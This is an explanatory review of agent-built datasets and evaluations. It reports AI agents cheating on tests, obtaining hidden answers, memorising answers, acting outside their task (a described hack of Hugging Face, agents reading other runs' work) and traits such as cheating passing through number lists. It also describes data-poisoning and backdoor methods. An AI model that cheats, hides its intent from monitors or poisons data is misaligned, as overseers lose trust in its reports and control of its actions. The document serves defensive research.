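The experiment is good evidence that agents can work fast and try many recipes. They produced 1,601 methods, of which Chen and colleagues flagged 2.4% for cheating. But many of the methods shared the same idea. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the literature. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents with the same weights and training data may produce more closely correlated research than people do. Trying a technique 150 times won't expose a flaw that the benchmarks miss.

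The data also contributed less than the training method, at least for sycophancy. When the agents could create any data but had to use standard supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Adding one more training technique raised this to 18.7%, and with no restrictions they reached 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model.

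### About 2,000 examples for Opus 4.8

In another experiment, the agent could only create data. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of that model's alignment training, and had to address all ten failures together. The score came from Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the conversations.

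Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that it had just over 2,000 training examples, while Chen and colleagues report about 2,400. The examples came from simple templates and public datasets.

A result this close with so little data is impressive, but the two training procedures had different goals. Sonnet 5 searched for data that would produce a good result on this audit, and the 65% comes from its best attempt. Anthropic's full training has to prepare a model for public use, including problems that the audit doesn't cover. The checkpoint had also already received some training on alignment-related data. Anthropic's claim that the new dataset is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure is therefore misleading if it suggests that the dataset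 could replace that procedure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Anthropic presents the experiment as a weaker model aligning a stronger one, though their scores on the index it uses are nearly equal, at 156 and 158. The model, the test and the training setup all differed from those in the sycophancy experiment, so it isn't clear why data alone achieved so much more here.

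### Selecting items for the 1,000-item test

The researcher could adapt Autodata's rule to her test. The agent would keep an item if a small chatbot gives way in at least three of five conversations and a larger one holds firm in at least four. That would remove items that are too easy and many that are so confusing that every chatbot gives way.

Selecting items this way would also change what the test measures. Suppose the small chatbot gives way on 12% of ordinary items, but the agent kept only items on which it gave way at least 60% of the time. The test could still help compare new chatbots, but the researcher couldn't use it to estimate how often a chatbot gives way in general. For that, she would need a random sample of valid items from before the selection.

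The rule also applies to items one at a time. If the agent discovers that the small chatbot always gives in when the user claims to be a teacher, it could write 1,000 versions of that objection, and they might all pass. Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that their system evaluates individual examples, and want to add measures of the whole dataset, such as diversity. In the meantime, the researcher could limit how many items use the same kind of objection.

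If she later used the items for training, higher scores wouldn't reveal other traits that the model had picked up from the generated text. An item with a wrong answer can also pass the rule. If the larger chatbot learned the same outdated count of Saturn's moons as the item writer, it may defend that count against a user who is correct, and the agent will keep the item.

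## Having agents vet datasets

Automatic rules let bad items through, as Autodata's final check showed, so someone has to read the items. An agent can do much of this reading, but "the agent checked the dataset" can mean any of four checks.

### Four questions about a dataset

| Question | What it means for the 1,000-item test | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the files load? | Every item has a question, an answer and an objection in the right format | A program |
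| Are the labels right? | Jupiter really does have the shortest day | A source or a calculation |
| Does the data measure what it claims to? | A chatbot that changes its answer has given in to the user and wasn't just confused by the question | Trial conversations and judgement |
| Is the data fit for this use? | The items can support the conclusion the researcher wants to draw | Knowledge of the purpose |

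A dataset can pass the first two checks and still be useless for its intended purpose. The UCR archive is a collection of 128 datasets for comparing programs that classify time series, such as heart traces. Three of the datasets come from an experiment that tested whether changes in blood pressure or airway pressure could reveal bleeding in pigs early. In the archive, however, the task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording. The files load and the labels name the right pig, but a high score doesn't show that a program can detect bleeding.

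Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 datasets to their origins and found that 52 of them don't pose a real prediction problem. In one, the task is to tell whether a record of electricity demand comes from the warm or the cold half of the year. In another, it is to tell which of two dates a heart trace comes from. A third labels movements by the actor's sex, but there were only two actors, so a program can get a perfect score by recognising the individual.

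In 41 datasets, the test data also aren't independent of the training data. Of the 180 test recordings in a dataset on power consumption, 67 are exact copies of training recordings. In a dataset on worm movement, a standard classifier got all ten copied recordings right but only 70% of the others. For another 65 datasets, there isn't enough information to tell whether the training and test data are properly separate.

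Whether this matters depends on what the archive is used for. Swelam and colleagues still consider it reasonable for comparing algorithms, but not for estimating how well those algorithms would do on real problems.

### Where agents go wrong with data

In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) tested whether agents could prepare other people's data for a new purpose. They gave Claude Code and Codex the data, code and paper from each of eight studies of mouse brains. The agents had to convert each dataset to a common format and use it to train a decoder, a program that predicts things like the animal's speed from its brain activity. Each agent converted each dataset three times.

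All 48 runs produced files in the right format and trained the decoder, but only 11 matched a human-written reference solution on every measure. Some of the differences were defensible, so Zhang and Branson also had two people rate the roughly 26 decisions in each run. Most decisions were fine, but few runs were free of mistakes. With 26 decisions, even a 5% chance of error on each would lead to at least one mistake in about three runs out of four.

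The mistakes were rarely failures to run the code. Most fell into five groups:

- **Filtering.** The agent kept or dropped trials or neurons without a good reason.
- **Time resolution.** It averaged the data too coarsely, or misaligned recordings made at different rates.
- **Processing.** It found the right data but calculated a variable from them in the wrong way.
- **Assumptions.** It took for granted what the data contained without checking the paper or the code.
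- **Variable names.** It guessed the meaning of a field from a misleading name. In the 1,000-item test, a field called "answer" could hold either the correct answer or the chatbot's.

A good downstream result doesn't rule out such mistakes. In one Claude Code run, the agent reduced each trial to about 12 time steps, compared with 265 in the reference solution. This discarded much of the brain activity the dataset was supposed to preserve. The decoder's accuracy still rose on four of the five variables, so an agent that kept the highest-scoring version would have kept this one.

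The same agent also made different mistakes on different runs. For about 5% of the decisions, one of its three attempts matched the reference and another was plainly wrong. Comparing two runs is therefore an easy way to find some errors, though not those an agent makes every time.

Newer models did better. Opus 5 averaged 91% acceptable decisions with a prompt that Zhang and Branson had revised after seeing the earlier failures. Some of its conversions still contained errors, and the 91% may be slightly too high because the revised prompt was tested on the same eight datasets.

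### Fourteen datasets in 81.5 hours

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory*, describe a system that creates and publishes datasets without a person approving each one. Dataset Factory turns public records into yes-or-no prediction tasks for a small research group. Its work has five steps:

1. **Discovery.** A model searches the web for a source, reads its field definitions and terms of use, and proposes what to predict, for which cases and from what information.
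2. **Construction.** A model writes the code that builds the dataset. It has no tools in this step, so it can't run the code.
3. **Execution.** A rented machine runs the code, checks the files and labels, and trains a simple prediction model as a baseline.
4. **Review.** A model reads the task description, the code and the reports from the checks. It can accept the dataset, ask for repairs or reject it, but it can't overrule a failed check.
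5. **Publication.** The system uploads the dataset to GitHub and Hugging Face, then downloads both copies to confirm that they are complete.

An ordinary program, the controller, moves each candidate through these steps. It also keeps the records, starts the machines and publishes the results, none of which the models can do. It limits each model task to ten minutes, and discovery and review tasks to twelve rounds of tool calls. It defers a candidate after five failed model tasks or five failed machine runs in the same stage, and it lets the reviewer send a dataset back to construction up to four times.

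People wrote the publication policy in advance. While the system was running, they changed how it connected to its model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and fixed a fault in its budget accounting. The records show no human changes to the sources, the labels or the decisions to accept.

Over 81.5 hours in November 2026, 54 candidates got through discovery:

| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Published | 14 |
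| Deferred without a working build | 35 |
| Deferred after too many repairs | 2 |
| Rejected | 2 |
| Still in progress | 1 |

Most of the rejected candidates failed because their code didn't run. Only 18 candidates had a working build, and the reviewer accepted 14 of those after 21 repair requests.

The whole period cost about $38, or $2.74 per published dataset. Half went to model usage and most of the rest to the rented machines. The figure includes failed attempts but not development or human labour. At the earlier example's rate of $75 an hour for the researcher's time, $2.74 would pay for about two minutes of reading.

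Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then had agents running Fable 5.2 carry out prediction experiments on the first twelve datasets. All twelve supported completed experiments. A separate model review of the same datasets nevertheless found problems in what they meant or how people could safely use them:

- In the data on medical devices, a recall without a date can count as no recall.
- In the data on airline routes, a route can seem to end and a new one begin when the carrier's code changes.
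- The data on wastewater include the previous year's outcome, which is legitimate information for a prediction. But someone with all the rows could find the answer to one year's question in the next year's row.

The review listed eight concerns, four of which the published documents didn't mention. The review was too limited to establish how many of the datasets are valid, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka say the number is unknown.

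### The research-grants dataset

One of the twelve datasets contradicted its own description. It uses records from SBIR, a US programme that gives small firms research awards in phases. The task is to predict whether a firm's first Phase I award will lead to a Phase II award from the same agency within four fiscal years. The mistake got through as follows:

1. The published selection rule states that "no outcome field is used to select rows."
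2. Some award records don't give the phase. If a firm received such an award in the following four years, it might have been a Phase II award, so the code marked the case as ambiguous and dropped the firm.
3. To do this, the code looked at later awards, which also determine the outcome. Later awards therefore helped decide which firms were in the dataset.
4. The model reviewer had the complete code and instructions to compare it with the population rules. It noted that the code excluded awards with missing phases, wrote "Population matches the rule", and accepted the dataset without asking for repairs.
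5. The controller published the dataset.
6. Another model review, working from the published code and selection rule, spotted the contradiction.
7. Agents completed their experiments on the dataset all the same. In all three attempts, they beat an untuned prediction model, so the results gave no sign that anything was wrong.

The reviewer that accepted the dataset hadn't received the full selection rule, so it couldn't compare that sentence with the code. It might have missed the contradiction anyway. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka suggest giving the reviewer the complete text and requiring it to check every inclusion rule against the code, but they haven't tested this.

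Dropping the ambiguous firms was reasonable, since counting them all as failures would have been worse. But a firm with no later awards can never be ambiguous in this way, so the filter may remove more successes than failures. If 400 of 1,000 firms win a Phase II award and the code drops 50 of them because of a missing phase, the success rate in the dataset is 350 out of 950, or 37% instead of 40%. Nobody has measured the real effect. Someone using the prediction model on new firms also couldn't apply the filter, because the later awards wouldn't have happened yet.

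The 1,000-item test could go wrong in the same way. If it is described as a representative set of facts, but the script dropped every fact on which two reference works disagreed, the description would be false even if every remaining item were correct. A reviewer needs to see the final description, the code and the rejected items together.

### Looping until a checker approves

The earlier example of an item writer that keeps trying assumed that the checker approved every good draft, but a real checker makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose 20% of the drafts are good, and the checker passes 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones:

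| Out of 1,000 drafts | Written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 200 | 180 |
| Bad | 800 | 80 |

The checker judges 90% of the drafts correctly, but 80 (31%) of the 260 items it accepts are bad. If the writer continues until the test has 1,000 accepted items, it needs about 3,850 drafts, and about 308 of the accepted items are bad.

In general, if a share *g* of the drafts is good, and the checker passes a share *a* of good drafts and *b* of bad ones, the bad share of the accepted items is

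(1 − *g*)*b* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

A better writer helps a great deal. If 80% of the drafts are good, only 2.7% of the items the same checker accepts are bad. With the original writer, the checker would have to accept no more than about one in every 440 bad drafts to get that share below 1%.

Agents can be much worse checkers than this. Zhang and Branson had Claude and Codex judge the decisions in the data conversions, with and without the reference solution. The last column puts their measured pass rates into the formula:

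| Checker | Good work passed | Bad work passed | Bad share of accepted items if 20% of drafts are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 10% | 31% |
| Codex, with the reference | 69% | 14% | 44% |
| Claude, with the reference | 80% | 28% | 59% |
| Codex, without it | 78% | 44% | 69% |
| Claude, without it | 92% | 72% | 76% |

Without the reference, the accepted work would be hardly better than the drafts, 80% of which are bad. Having one company's model judge the other's work didn't help. These judges were assessing difficult scientific decisions, and comparing a quiz answer with a saved passage should be easier. The standard was also partly a matter of opinion, since a second person agreed with only 60% of the mistakes the first had identified. But agents also review code badly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), agents were right 53% of the time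 when asked whether finished programs were correct.

Feedback can make this worse. Suppose an item gives an outdated count of Saturn's moons, and the checker rejects it because the saved passage doesn't contain that number. The writer can correct the count or find an older page that contains the outdated one. Either version will pass, but the outdated count is now harder to recognise as an error because it has a source.

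If this kind of feedback raises the share of good drafts from 20% to 40% but also raises the pass rate for bad drafts from 10% to 30%, the share of accepted drafts that are bad rises slightly, from 31% to 33%. The checker also accepts 54% of drafts instead of 26%, so the writer appears in the log to be improving quickly.

The checker can reduce this problem by sending an item back to the stage where the fault arose. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), a system in which agents improve language models, the vetting agent can approve the data, return them to construction, or return them to selection. A badly written example goes back to construction. If the source was unsuitable, rewriting won't fix the example, so it goes back to selection. The agent's instructions also rule out approving data only because the format looks correct. In the example with Saturn's moons, the item should go back to the source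 finder.

A review loop is also safer if approval isn't the only evidence. Cuadron and Gupta created 5,600 programming requests for their benchmark and had models from three families read each one, with rewrites until all three accepted the same text. They also had two models attempt every request without seeing the hidden tests, and between them the two solved 78%. The team examined the rest for requirements that the tests enforced but the text left out. A model reviewer can overlook a missing requirement, but failed attempts give the team a reason to look for one. The team also checked that the original developers' code passed every hidden test.

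### How many items a person should read

A person can estimate the share of bad items in a dataset by reading a random sample. If 1% of the items in a very large dataset are defective, the chance that *n* random items are all clean is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 items. So a researcher who reads about 300 random items and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the items in the dataset are defective.

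About 260 clean items would be enough for the 1,000-item test, because a sample that size covers a large part of it. Checking them takes her 13 hours at three minutes per item. If the loop has left 308 bad items in the test, she will find out much sooner, since ten items picked at random would all be clean only about 2% of the time.

A good dataset can fail this audit. If five of the 1,000 items are defective, the test meets the 1% standard, but she has about a 78% chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of 260. She would then have to read more items to show at 95% confidence that the test meets the standard. If she finds a defect, she should work out what caused it and look for others like it. If the agent revises the test after the audit, she needs a new random sample.

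The calculation assumes that she notices every defect in the items she reads. If she notices only 60% of them, finding no defects in about 300 items from a large dataset supports an upper limit of 1.7% on the defect rate instead of 1%. She would need to find none in about 500 items to get back to 1%.

An audit of the accepted items also can't reveal what is missing. In the research-grants dataset, someone could have checked 300 rows, found each one correct, and still missed the firms that the code had dropped. In the loop above, the checker would reject about 77 good drafts by the time it had accepted 1,000 items. If most of those drafts concerned disputed facts, the test would be skewed towards easy facts, so she should also read some of the rejected drafts.

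### Where people come in

Projects that combined agents with human review have had people review everything, settle only the difficult cases, or write the first items themselves. For *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code turn published creativity tests into programs that run under a common system. For *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) wrote ordinary office requests that an agent could carry out in a harmful way, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's resignation and revealing it in a shared calendar. The UCR audit used agents to research where each dataset came from.

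| | What agents did | What people did | What could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaty and colleagues | Built every entry | Reviewed every entry | Faults deep in the scoring code |
| Swelam and colleagues | Researched and checked every dataset | Decided disputed and low-confidence verdicts | Mistakes on which the agents agreed |
| Li and colleagues | Helped to explore the records, then expanded the collection | Led the writing of 63 tasks and reviewed all 110 | Dangers that neither the people nor their examples suggested |

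For AGC-Bench, four people checked whether each agent-built entry used the original prompts, read the data correctly and scored the answers appropriately. They corrected mistakes and either approved the entry or recorded why they rejected it. The agents built 159 working entries, of which 78 are in the first release.

The team also analysed 155 completed attempts to build an entry. The most common failure was inventing a scoring method, usually when the original paper hadn't described its own precisely. The next most common was leaving out the settings for a model judge. Agents also paraphrased prompts instead of copying them, and occasionally reversed the direction of a task or turned a test with pictures into a text-only one. A program with any of these errors can still run and produce a score that looks normal. The system now compares the agent's scoring method with the paper's before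 a trial run, and the agent has to cite a source for the method it used.

Even reviewing every entry doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. The team later found a fault in 23 of the 35 components that read scores from a model judge's reply. These components took the first whole number in the reply, so "meets 2 of the criteria, score: 4" could count as a 2, and they recorded a zero when they couldn't read a score. The contamination was small, at 0.32%, but a reviewer could read the scoring instructions closely and still miss the fault. Testing the components on a few awkward replies with known scores would be a better check.

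Swelam and colleagues needed far less human time per dataset. One agent read the original publication and filled in a record, quoting the passage supporting each important claim. It was told to write "unknown" instead of guessing, and that a fluent account without evidence was a defect. A second agent read all the references before looking at the record, so the first agent's account couldn't influence its reading. Claude Opus and GPT Astra then separately checked the published table against the records, and another agent reconciled their answers. Swelam and colleagues decided the verdict themselves whenever the agents disagreed or the reconciling agent had low confidence.

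Sending only disputed verdicts to people focuses their time on the cases that most obviously need it, but no person sees a case where the agents make the same mistake. Requiring each agent to support its verdict with a quotation reduces this risk. People could check a random sample of the undisputed verdicts to see how often the agents are wrong together, but the procedure as described doesn't include this step.

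People designed the first BARC-Bench tasks by exploring each simulated workplace and identifying a legitimate request, a safe way to carry it out and the action that would cause harm. Another reviewer removed two tasks, leaving 63. Models then wrote 47 more of the same kind, and three further reviewers took part in the final review of all 110. Li and colleagues point out that two generated requests may test the same decision, so the number of tasks isn't a count of separate dangers.

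The final review involved judgement that is hard to put into a rule. Suppose a user says approval arrived this morning, but an older record still lists it as pending. A checker that only compares the request with the record would find a contradiction. The reviewers considered whether the user could know something the record didn't yet show, and whether that workplace required written approval.

Li and colleagues also compared their model judge with three people on 300 attempts at the tasks. The judge agreed with the majority 90% of the time, and pairs of people agreed with each other 93.3% of the time. But the people had seen the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own, so the true agreement could be lower. For the 1,000-item test, people should score the hundred conversations before they see the judge's verdicts.

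People don't have to check what a program can calculate. In *SPRING-5* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faulty documentation for software tools, a program recalculates every answer from the underlying data, and the build fails if the result doesn't match the expected answer. Two engineers went through all twenty groups of tasks with the dataset's author. They judged whether a competent engineer could guess each fault from the tool alone, and whether the corrected documentation gave away the task.

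The researcher can combine these approaches. She could write the first thirty items herself to give the agent examples of fair objections. Two checkers running different models would then compare every answer with its saved passage and quote the sentence that supports it. If they disagree about 60 items, reviewing those at ten minutes each would take her ten hours. She would then spend 13 hours checking a random 260 items from the finished test, including ones on which the checkers agreed. Her reviews would take 23 hours in total, compared with the 50 she would need to check every item herself.

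## Cheating, inherited traits and actions outside the task

The researcher's reading would tell her whether the items are sound, but the test also depends on the model judge. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 85 of the hundred conversations that the agent may use to improve it, and the agent reports 94. It could have reached that number in four ways:

| | What the agent did | What would expose it |
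|---|---|---|
| Honest error | It wrote a scoring script that counts nine unreadable verdicts as agreements, and didn't notice | Running the script on a few replies with known scores |
| Overfitting to the score | It tried a hundred rewordings and kept the one that happened to suit these conversations | The held-out conversations |
| Breaking a rule to raise the score | It copied nine of the human scores into the judge's instructions, which the project's rules forbid | The judge's instructions, or the held-out conversations |
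| Acting outside the task | It emailed the people who had scored the conversations and persuaded them to change nine scores | The checksum of the score file, or the held-out conversations |

The log would accurately record 94% in every case, and a registry of measured numbers would accept it. On the held-out conversations, agreement would fall back to about 85% if the agent had found a lucky wording, copied the scores or had them changed. It would probably stay near 94% if the script was at fault, because it would count unreadable verdicts as agreements there too.

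An agent has cheated, rather than overfitted, if it broke a rule it knew about. Codex wrote memorised verse numbers into its programs, but *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* points out that Codex's instructions did not prohibit this. If they had, it would have been cheating.

An action outside the task needn't raise the score, and the agent may mean well. The nine human scores might have been wrong, but nobody had allowed the agent to contact the scorers. People who change their scores because the judge disagrees also no longer provide an independent check on the judge.

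Agents can also do serious harm without breaking any rule. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that agents' mistakes will look different from people's, so reviewers who rely on knowing what their colleagues tend to get wrong may miss them.

### How often agents cheat

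In an August 2026 Anthropic study, agents tried to correct ten alignment failures. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by obtaining test answers and reporting only favourable results, so it had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work. Opus found cheating attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4%.

A monitoring agent had also checked every method's code before it ran. According to Chen and colleagues, each approval applied only to the exact code checked, so any edit required a new approval. The program that scored the models rejected methods without one. The research agent also had to finish describing its method before it saw a result.

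The audit detected 39 attempts, but the actual number may differ. If there were no false alarms and the audit found four in five attempts, the actual number is about 49, or 3%. If it found one in five, the actual number is about 195, or 12%.

Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning. An agent that writes "I could get the answers from here" before trying to do so is easy to catch. The company warns that this might not hold for future models. A model that didn't write down its intention could cheat more and still show a lower rate in the same audit. The auditor was also the same model as the agents it checked, so it may share their blind spots.

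The researcher could test such an audit by adding obvious violations to 20 transcripts and counting how many the auditor finds. If it finds 16, she knows it misses some cheating even when the transcript clearly shows it. She still doesn't know how well it detects cheating that leaves no trace in the reasoning.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter a great deal when an agent keeps the best of many attempts. The study produced about 160 methods for each failure. Suppose 2.4% of methods involve cheating and one cheat in ten passes every check. A search of 160 methods then has about a 32% chance of containing at least one undetected cheat. A successful cheat also tends to score well, so the agent is more likely to choose it than an average legitimate method.

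For this reason, the winning method deserves a much closer look than one picked at random. Chen and colleagues had some protection against cheating, because the agents never saw the examples in any test and the operating system blocked their access to the held-out data. Cheating on the other benchmarks would therefore not easily explain the gains on the held-out ones.

A low rate of cheating in one project doesn't guarantee a low rate with other models or tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test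 environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
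| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the three cheated tasks are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The lowest figure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the three honestly. The highest gives it credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the cheated tasks can remove the most informative ones, and it left METR with no data for several such long tasks.

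METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. It also notes that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats. A researcher should therefore state which shortcuts she forbids and decide how to count violations before she sees the scores.

METR found it partly reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, since OpenAI would then probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. It would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is close to Anthropic's concern about its own audit. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

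### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The agents in Anthropic's study weren't allowed to train on data from a stronger model, mainly so that any improvement would come from their own method. It also matters which model wrote the data because of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to that trait.

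Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. Tell a model that it loves pandas and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Remove any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
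4. Train a second copy of the original model, the student, on these answers. The student never sees the instruction about pandas.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student, which learned from a teacher with no special instruction.

The student tended to name the teacher's favourite more often than the control student did. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

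Reading the numbers wouldn't have revealed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple program to tell the two teachers' lists apart, and it did barely better than chance. A person or model vetting the data would find nothing wrong, since each list is exactly what the teacher was supposed to write.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love pandas shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student that starts from the same base model can learn to imitate those numbers by shifting in the same direction, so it picks up the preference too.

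A different base model has different internals, so training on the same numbers needn't make it favour pandas. The paper tested this with OLMo and Qwen, using each as teacher for the other, and found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. For example, Qwen named cats in 2.0% of answers before training on numbers from an OLMo model that favoured cats, and in 1.2% afterwards.

The effect also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a common method that takes less compute than training the whole model because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student mentioned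 wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable way of passing on behaviour. Later experiments covered more traits and tasks, but they do not settle this question because they also used LoRA. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found uneven transfer in eight new kinds of training task. When the teacher wrote summaries, a preference for whales was passed on almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never was. The paper also presents a method and reports that it can detect and prevent the transfer without harming task performance.

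Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that a tendency to cheat can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless preference for an animal. They altered Qwen3.6-27B to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by cheating, then trained three students on 100,000 lists of numbers from this teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers didn't cheat more than the original.

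At each step, these students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, whereas a written dataset would contain only the token the teacher chose. In another of the experiments, the teacher answered in French whenever a question included a woman's name. The habit passed to students through 90,000 number lists with probabilities, but plain text required 4.5 million lists and had a weaker effect.

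Some traits can be passed on with much less text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in words, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%. A student from a different model family didn't improve. They present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, and don't claim to know how much it matters when companies train models.

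The 1,000-item test is safe from this problem as long as people use it only for testing, because a chatbot doesn't learn from a test. But a model trained on the items may pick up traits from the model that wrote them. The dataset's description should therefore name the model that wrote the items, so that anyone planning to train on them can choose a base model from a different family or check the trained model for traits unrelated to the items.

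It is still worth using a model to filter the items, because it can remove wrong answers and unfair objections. But filtering can't ensure that the items are free of inherited traits, because a trait may not be visible in any single item.

### Planted documents

Subliminal learning can happen by accident, whereas in data poisoning someone deliberately plants examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Attackers often try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing is likely to miss it.

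In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many planted documents it takes to poison a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more data, as developers normally do. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, a behavior that is harmless and easy to measure.

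A hundred documents weren't enough to do this reliably, but 250 were, whatever the size of the model. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so if the effect had depended on the share of planted documents, an attacker would have needed over 5,000 to affect the largest models equally. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion.

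Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave finished models further training. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. They also found that continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

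The study put the planted documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past a developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) followed planted web content through collection and filtering. It estimates that public comments have only a 0.15% probability of inclusion, but that even this could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a large public training set.

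Filters can do badly on smaller datasets too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary ones, mostly to test whether filters would find them. It tried three programs that look for unusual text and a model judge that rated the quality of each example. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject.

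A person reading a random 300 of those examples would see about six poisoned ones, but would probably approve them for the same reason. The audit of random items in the previous section works for defects that a careful reader can recognise, but it protects much less against examples designed to look normal.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) connect poisoning with subliminal learning in *Phantom Transfer*. They passed a hidden favourable attitude between different base models, even after a model had filtered the data. The attitude's strength depended on the share of affected examples, not their number. Using a different base model therefore reduces the risk of inherited traits but doesn't eliminate it. The dependence on share also differs from Souly's result, so no single safe number or percentage of suspect data applies to every kind of poisoning.

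Draganov and colleagues recommend recording where data came from, checking the dataset as a whole and auditing the model after training. For the 1,000-item test, the source finder should save the web address of the source for every fact, and the researcher could limit each website to ten items. One dishonest website could then spoil at most 1% of the test. The limit helps less if the same person controls many websites, or if someone adds the items to a training set, where a small number of examples may be enough to affect the model.

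### Limits the agent can't change

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI was evaluating took part in a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each in its own sandbox (an environment meant to isolate a program). The attack was far outside their task. Instructions alone can't reliably keep an agent within its task, so its environment has to limit what it can reach, and someone has to check that those limits hold.

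Smaller projects have the same problem. During the work on *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, a Codex run read the results of earlier runs and the unfinished work of a Claude Code run. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" without being asked. The instructions didn't explicitly forbid either action, and neither agent needed bad intentions to use information it could access.

In their second study, the researchers threw out the affected attempts and gave every later run a fresh copy of the project, with no test data and nothing from other runs. They recommend isolating runs "by construction, not instruction", using held-out data, and leaving the answers out of the feedback. They also recommend checking the agent's memory and settings for information it could carry between runs, and reporting the parts of a score separately.

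Codex stopped memorising verse numbers after the redesign, which is encouraging because the precautions take little effort and don't require anyone to know its intentions. Both agents also showed some restraint by declining to fit their programs to a training example they had each identified as probably mislabelled. People later confirmed the mistake and corrected the label.

The researcher can set up similar limits before the work on her judge begins. The agent gets a key that works only for the chatbot and stops working at the spending limit. The agent has no access to her email. A separate program calculates the scores, and the agent can't edit that program or the file of human scores. The held-out conversations stay on another computer.

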